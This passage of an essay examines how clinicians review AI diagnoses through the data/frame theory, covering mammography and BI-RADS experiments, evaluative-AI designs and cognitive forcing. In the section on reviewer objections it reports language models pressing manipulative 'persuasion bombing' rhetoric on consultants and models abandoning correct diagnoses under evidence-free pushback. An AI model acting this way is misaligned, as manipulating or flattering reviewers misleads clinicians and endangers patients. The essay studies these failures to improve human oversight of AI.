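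Dratsch has proposed showing the probability of each AI output, according to RSNA, the radiological society that published the mammogram study. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking experiment, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, that hints this can work. Ten readers examined 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with commercial software that marked suspicious areas and scored each from 0 to 100. In one normal mammogram, the software marked three areas and scored them 35, 35 and 10. Six readers had wrongly marked something in it when reading alone, but only two did so with the software. Across all 14 cases with false marks, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without. The low scores may have reassured them, although Chen's team did not vary the scores to test this.

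An AI can also change how sure the reviewer is. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, describes an experiment with ten residents in which AI changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings and the resident's confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. When only confidence changed, residents gave trust in the AI as the reason 83% of the time, rather than anything they had found by looking again. The paper calls this possible "passive reassurance". An accuracy score would not measure this effect, but it would matter in Morrison and colleagues' model, because a doctor who is surer of a diagnosis gives less weight to the next contrary fact.

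None of these experiments varied the AI's stated confidence in the same wrong diagnosis, so the size of its effect on reviewers is unknown. Reviewers would be rational to give that confidence some weight if it usually matched the AI's accuracy.

### When the reviewer objects and the AI replies

The people Klein's group studied had to think of their own excuses for a fact that didn't fit, but a reviewer working with a chatbot can ask it for one. Suppose she types that the patient's photographs show no blackheads, and the chatbot replies that phone cameras often miss small ones. That may be true, but the chatbot can produce an equally fluent excuse for the flushing and for other facts that don't fit, including some she could never have explained away herself. If excuses are this easy to get, even a reviewer who began with real doubts could come to discount what she sees, as the overconfident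 doctor does in Morrison and colleagues' model.

The closest evidence comes from business. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged a language model's analysis, it argued harder for its conclusion instead of revising it, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". According to MIT Sloan, the model first added statistics and other information supporting its original conclusion, then used more emotional language if the consultants kept pushing. The commentator Stephen Downes objects that the model was GPT-4 from 2023 and that the business task may have had no correct answer. If it had none, the study can't show that the model was arguing for wrong answers.

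Models can also change a diagnosis too easily when challenged. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), patients disputed a model's diagnosis over three turns. The first objection contained no new clinical information, but for all but one of the models tested, at least 70% of the changes in the leading diagnosis came after it. The exception, Gemma-3-27B, had changed its diagnosis in 38% of conversations after one objection and in 71% after three. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 first defended its answer with evidence, then switched after repeated challenges that added no evidence.

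For a reviewer, the question is how much the AI's reply reveals about who is right. The experiment by Lopez and colleagues, in which simulated clinicians disputed models' diagnoses, allows a rough answer. Suppose that a clinician and a model disagree, that one of them is right, and that each was equally likely to be. The rates at which the models conceded then imply the following:

| Model | If the model concedes, chance that the clinician is right | If the model holds firm, chance that the model is right |
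|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | Close to 100%, but it almost never held firm |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 65% | 79% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | About 80% | 56% |

GPT-5 with extended reasoning was the least likely of the three models to change its answer when challenged, so a clinician could learn more from a change in its answer than from a change in the others', and less when its answer stayed the same. These figures probably make the models look better than they are, because Lopez and colleagues used only conversations in which the model had already listed the correct diagnosis among its possibilities. A model that had never listed it might be less likely to change its answer.

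The data/frame theory does not account for an AI whose response to an objection depends more on how it was trained than on the patient. A reviewer who treats that response as a colleague's considered opinion may drop a sound objection when the AI rebuts it fluently, or become more confident in a bad objection when the AI readily agrees with it.

No published experiment appears to have tested how an AI's reply to a contrary fact affects clinicians' review of its diagnosis. Researchers would need to show reviewers a wrong diagnosis, wait for them to raise a contrary fact, and then vary whether the AI gives a reason to disregard the fact, concedes immediately, or only acknowledges it. They would also need cases where the AI was right, to see whether the replies that keep reviewers from correcting wrong diagnoses also keep them from rejecting correct ones.

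### Facts the AI leaves out

All these triggers depend on the reviewer seeing a fact that contradicts the diagnosis. An AI can prevent this by failing to mention a fact that she could still see for herself, or by giving her a summary that omits it.

Chen's experiment shows how serious the first can be. When the software failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Sensitivity fell even though the readers were experienced. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, give the readers' median experience as 14 years. Every reader also had the whole mammogram on the screen, so the fact was available.

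Under the theory, attention would explain this. The readers did look slightly less with AI, making 0.44 fixations a second compared with 0.47 without it, and each fixation was slightly shorter. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a similar shift in a Dutch study, where radiologists using AI spent more time on the areas it had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. But a 6% drop in fixation rate seems too small to explain losing nearly half the cancers. Some readers may have looked at a tumour and taken the lack of an AI mark as evidence that it was harmless. Averages over a whole case can't distinguish those readers from others who never looked at it.

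The theory's triggers work best when an AI adds a false mark, because the mark shows the reader where to look and she can see whether the tissue there looks right. They work poorly when the AI misses something, since she then has no mark to draw her attention to the spot.

Summaries make this worse, because the reviewer may see nothing else. If an AI interviews a patient and leaves the flushing out of its note, a physician who reads only the note has no contrary fact to notice, explain away or weigh. Approving the diagnosis of acne may then be the most reasonable decision given what she has read. The studies described so far did not test this, because Google's reviewers had the full transcript beside the AI's draft, the specialists who used PreA could question the patient, and the residents' written reports contained all the findings.

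Expertise might still help, since people can also have expectancies about what a record should contain. The general in the Marine Corps exercise looked for a second tank because its absence seemed odd. A dermatologist may likewise notice that a note on a 45-year-old's red cheeks has no information about flushing, and ask about it. To test this, researchers could remove one decisive fact from an AI's summary, leave it in the full record, and count how many reviewers look for it there.

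## Review designs that put a rival diagnosis before the reviewer

The fifth prediction was that reviewers given a rival diagnosis would correct a wrong AI diagnosis more often than reviewers only warned that the AI might be wrong. No published experiment with clinicians appears to have tested this directly by showing both groups the same wrong diagnosis.

The closest evidence comes from AI systems that listed alternatives below their first choice. In the one orthopaedic case where the AI's first choice was wrong but an alternative was right, most of the senior physicians chose the alternative. Google's g-AMIE listed the right diagnosis further down in six of the cases where its first choice was wrong, yet the reviewers' edits worsened diagnoses more often than they improved them. A low place on the list marks a diagnosis as less likely, so the reviewers had some reason to pass over it.

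### Diseases that share symptoms

Experienced doctors often already have the rival diagnoses in mind as a logical competitor set, the group of diseases that look alike at first. According to Commoncog, this helps because people who have used a fact to anchor one frame find it hard to use the same fact to anchor another. The physician in the chest-pain case took the pain and the heart tracing as signs of a heart attack, and she had to find new anchors before she thought of the aorta.

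A doctor who works with a competitor set connects the pain to three diseases from the start: a heart attack, a clot in the lung and a torn aorta. If she rules out one, the pain is still evidence for the other two. Sieck and colleagues hold that working from competing frames also makes a person's search more directed and efficient. For example, a second troponin test would do little to distinguish the three diseases, since troponin can rise in all of them, but a difference in blood pressure between the arms points to a torn aorta.

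In *Expert Medical Decision-Making*, Hudson and Singh (2017) apply the data/frame theory to physicians and note that expert clinicians generate only two or three possible diagnoses. According to Commoncog, experts make worse decisions when they hold more than two or three frames at once. But the early lists that made British family doctors more accurate had 17 diseases on average, so a long list isn't necessarily harmful. The doctors may have considered only a few of the diseases listed.

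### Keeping a record of the anchors

According to Commoncog, Klein's group suggested that software for analysts should record the facts that anchor the current frame and those the analyst considered as anchors but discarded. Because a frame rests on three or four anchors at most, the record would be short. An analyst whose frame broke down could reassess the anchors or build a new frame from the discarded facts, and colleagues could criticise the choice.

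In the chest-pain case, the record would have listed the pain and the tracing as anchors. The discarded facts would have been the ache between the shoulder blades, which the physician blamed on moving boxes, and the difference in blood pressure between the arms, which she blamed on a loose cuff. Each explanation was plausible, but together the two facts suggest a torn aorta. The record could help people who explain away facts one at a time and never consider them together.

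A reviewer of an AI's diagnosis did not choose its anchors, so she would have to name the facts she thinks support it. Miller proposes a similar record, which would also cover the rejected alternatives, the reasons for rejecting them and any evidence the clinician had but the software lacked. Both ideas are still proposals. Commoncog describes testing such software by planting false data in a simulated case and timing how long people take to notice.

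### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

Miller argues that a single recommendation encourages people to fixate on it, and that the usual explanations make this worse because they support only the recommended option. He calls his alternative "evaluative AI" and bases it on the data/frame theory. The software narrows the possibilities to a few without indicating which is right. The clinician chooses one to examine, sees the evidence for and against it, and can then do the same with another.

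In his mock-up, a skin lesion could be any of seven conditions, and the screen highlights three as likely. A clinician who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees the evidence for it (the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back) and against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). The clinician therefore sees contrary facts without first having to think of a competing frame.

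Strictly speaking, this replaces the review of an AI's diagnosis, because the AI gives the clinician no diagnosis to approve. Miller also describes a version closer to review, in which the clinician picks a diagnosis and the software steps in only if its output strongly conflicts with that choice. He recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore. An app that produces acne prescriptions within 15 minutes, for many patients, is a poor match for it.

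### How software can weigh the evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of evaluative AI around a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a fact x and a hypothesis h, it is

log [ P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false) ].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative one counts against it. Because the weights are logarithms, adding them is the same as multiplying odds, which again requires the facts to be independent.

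The table applies this to the patient with rosacea, using invented numbers and assuming that acne is the only other possibility.

| | Effect on the odds of acne | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds of four to one | × 4 | +1.39 |
| Bumps on the cheeks | × 2 | +0.69 |
| No blackheads | ÷ 3 | −1.10 |
| Flushing in warm rooms | ÷ 6 | −1.79 |
| Total | 0.44 to one | −0.81 |

The probability of acne is 31%, so rosacea is the better diagnosis. If the app had not asked about flushing, the probability of acne would be 73%, and the evidence listed for both diagnoses would omit the most important fact.

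Le and colleagues also let decision-makers multiply each fact's weight by how important they think the fact is. A clinician who knows that hair over a lesion is irrelevant can set its multiplier to zero, but a fixated reviewer could do the same to a fact that matters. If she blames the camera for the missing blackheads and gives their absence no weight, acne rises from 31% to 57% and becomes the leading diagnosis again. Such software can therefore accommodate a knowledge shield as easily as a sound correction. The change would leave a record, though, so researchers could count how often reviewers remove contrary facts, which the experiments on AI diagnoses have not measured.

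### House prices and incomes

Le and colleagues tested their design in two experiments with members of the public, who judged from six features whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three price ranges but no prediction.

Participants who saw evidence for every option made more accurate decisions than the other two groups did. They followed the AI's errors less often than those who saw its prediction, but also missed slightly more of its correct answers. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) reports a similar experiment with a different result, and also reports that the design did not make decisions slower.

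Kornowicz's participants looked at 20 characteristics of each of four people and estimated the chance that the person earned more than the median income. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Some worked alone, and others saw a recommendation, the evidence for and against, or both. The evaluative AI group had to click buttons to see the evidence. Their decisions were not significantly better, and participants engaged with the evidence only superficially.

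The extra clicks may explain part of the difference, since Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically. That explanation would fit the idea that people save effort. With only four estimates from each person, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

Neither task tests the prediction about rivals well. A price range is not an explanation that ties facts together, so participants had little opportunity to fixate on a frame. The income task had only two possible answers, so anyone who doubted one already had the other, whereas a physician who doubts a heart attack may not know what else to consider. Le and colleagues also found that people who saw evidence for every option relied on it more than on their own background knowledge. In medicine, that could weaken the expectancies that help experts notice an AI's mistakes.

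The PreA chatbot brought a similar design into real clinics, but specialists spent only about 15 seconds on each report. Chanda and colleagues warn that evidence meant to help people check an answer can replace the check. This risk also applies to evaluative AI.

### A prototype for skin cancer

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working program that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. *Domain 2*, a supplement to a user study of skin cancer diagnosis, contains questions about the advantages and disadvantages of this approach compared with a recommendation, and about whether participants used evidence they had found in the image themselves. Their answers could show whether a rival diagnosis leads people to look for new facts or only to read what the software displays.

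In *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Zheng, Miller and colleagues (2025) go further and let the clinician change the software's reasoning. Their prototype has three functions.

The first extracts evidence by having an AI model examine a magnified image of the lesion for seven features that dermatologists use, such as streaks and the pattern of pigment. A heatmap shows where the model found them. The clinician can correct a feature, or mark a suspicious area and have the software suggest what it might contain.

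The second retrieves hypotheses using conformal prediction, which produces a set of diagnoses that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of cases. The set can change when the clinician corrects the evidence. In the paper's example, melanoma appears only after a correction. The clinician can also add her own diagnosis.

The third scores each hypothesis by weighing the features for and against it. The screen shows which features the clinician has confirmed and which only the AI has reported, and she can remove a feature from either side.

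Zheng and colleagues also express the theory as a procedure. The software extracts evidence, retrieves hypotheses and gives each a score between 0 and 1. If no score reaches a threshold, it looks for more evidence, more hypotheses or both. Otherwise it stops and returns the highest-scoring hypothesis. The threshold quantifies the theory's stopping rule, that the facts and the frame must agree, but the software doesn't check how close the other scores are. With a threshold of 0.8, it would stop and return a harmless mole that scored 0.85 even if melanoma scored 0.84.

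The procedure also leaves out the half of Klein's theory in which the frame guides what a person looks for. It extracts evidence from the raw information without using the hypotheses, so in the prototype the clinician has to provide that guidance by marking areas she finds suspicious. Zheng and colleagues have announced a study with dermatologists, but the paper reports no user tests.

### When the rival comes from the same AI

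One model performs all three functions of the prototype. If it misses a feature that points to melanoma, it will either leave melanoma off the list or score it too low. The clinician sees several diagnoses and may feel that she has compared them fairly, although they all depend on the same faulty reading. She can correct that reading only if she notices the feature herself.

The right diagnosis was missing from the AI's list in five of the 11 cases that g-AMIE got wrong and in three of the four wrong cases in the orthopaedic study. In those cases, a reviewer who compared every diagnosis on the list would still have chosen a wrong one. Conformal prediction limits how often the right diagnosis is left out on average, but the omissions may be concentrated among unusual patients, for whom a reviewer most needs help.

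A second AI could supply the rival diagnosis, though models that learned from similar data may make similar mistakes. The rival could also be the reviewer's own diagnosis, given before seeing the AI's. In the Madrid study of simulated consultations, physicians who could not see the assistant avoided its mistake in 28 of the 47 consultations where it was wrong. In those 28, asking for the physician's answer first would have revealed a disagreement, although the physician's answer could also have been wrong.

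### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept an AI's answer. Participants had to decide before seeing the recommendation, ask to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. According to Miller's summary, these designs slightly reduced over-reliance but made no significant difference to overall performance. Participants may have rejected some of the AI's correct answers, or the improvement may have been too small to detect.

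The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's results showed the same pattern, giving slightly more correct answers when the AI was wrong and slightly fewer when it was right. Le and colleagues list longer decision times and lower trust among the drawbacks of cognitive forcing.

People may also dislike it, as Buçinca's participants did. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 whether they would prefer an adviser who announces an answer or one who comments on their ideas, all but three chose the second. But his audience was only stating a preference and didn't have to do the work, as Buçinca's participants did.

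### Warnings, training and learning to doubt

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fact-checking, divides remedies for over-reliance into two groups. The first, which includes cognitive forcing and evaluative AI, encourages people to consider the evidence themselves. The second helps them judge how reliable the system is, for example by showing how certain it is. Warnings belong to the second group, so the fifth prediction implies that the first group should work better.

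Warnings have not reliably kept clinicians from following wrong AI advice. Clinicians reading chest X-rays followed it despite a warning, and the physicians in the Qazi trial did worse with wrong advice despite a 20-hour course. However, these studies had no comparison group without the warning or training, so the warnings may have prevented some errors. They may also have caused others. The orthopaedic physicians, whose instructions stressed that the AI could be wrong, often gave a wrong final answer when the correct one was on the screen.

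Training can also target fixation itself. Rudolph worked with anaesthesia teachers at Harvard Medical School on a technique for reducing it and a programme to teach the technique. After testing them, she revised the theory behind them and some of the measures. She concluded that the residents lacked skills of reflection rather than technical knowledge. This conflicts with the view of Klein's group that experts do better because they know more. In line with the group's view, Sieck and colleagues propose short exercises in which trainees explain a scenario and then compare their answers with an expert's.

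Across seven studies in *The Question of Questioning* (2024), Lehman examined how people come to doubt a frame unprompted and tested three strategies for prompting that doubt. The strategies are based on counterfactual thinking, which means imagining that some detail had been different. A medical version might ask the physician what would explain the readings if the cuff were not loose. This question falls between a warning and a rival diagnosis, because it points her to one fact but leaves her to find the new frame. Lehman applied one of the strategies to academic hiring, so how well it works on diagnoses is unknown.

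### What each design gains and costs

| Design | When the AI is wrong | When the AI is right | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer answers first (dog X-rays) | 66% correct, compared with 62% for AI-first | 94% correct, compared with 96% | Usually longer |
| Evidence for every option (house prices) | Fewer people follow the error | Slightly more people miss the correct answer | No longer |
| Warnings and training | No comparison with an untrained or unwarned group | No comparison | Little per case, but a course can take 20 hours |
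| Recorded anchors, skin cancer prototype | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Kornowicz's experiment does not fit the table because it measured overall accuracy, which did not improve significantly. The figures for the dog X-rays could easily be due to chance, and the house price experiments involved members of the public. No design has yet been shown to help physicians reject wrong AI diagnoses without also rejecting correct ones.

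### Too many rivals

Rival diagnoses can also make a reviewer give up a correct diagnosis. In Morrison and colleagues' model, a doctor normally needs about four minutes to develop an alternative. A screen that keeps suggesting rivals might halve that time. The table shows what would happen to a doctor with a moderate loop (k = 0.5), with all other settings unchanged.

| Starting confidence | First diagnosis | Alternatives take 4 minutes | Alternatives take 2 minutes |
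|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Wrong | Dropped after 3.9 minutes | Dropped after 1.9 minutes |
| 50% | Correct | Kept | Dropped after 3.1 minutes |
| 80% | Wrong | Dropped after 9.3 minutes | Dropped after 7.1 minutes |
| 80% | Correct | Kept | Kept |

When rivals come quickly, the doctor who starts at 50% abandons a wrong diagnosis sooner, but she also abandons a correct one. At that point she has completed only about a third of the treatment steps and has therefore seen few confirming cues. The simulated doctor never returns to a diagnosis she has dropped, so she goes on to one wrong diagnosis after another, like the residents who jumped between diagnoses. A real physician could go back, but would have lost time.

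The doctor who starts at 80% benefits from the rival diagnoses without losing the correct one. So in the model, a recommendation from a reliable AI protects against endless switching, and evaluative AI loses that protection because it gives no recommendation. The times are only illustrative, because the two-minute figure is an assumption and the model was fitted to anaesthesia trainees in one emergency.

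Limiting the list to two or three rivals might reduce the danger. Before suggesting another diagnosis, the software could also prompt the reviewer for a test that distinguishes the leading diagnosis from its nearest rival. The residents who cleared the blocked tube did much the same, testing each diagnosis more fully before moving on.
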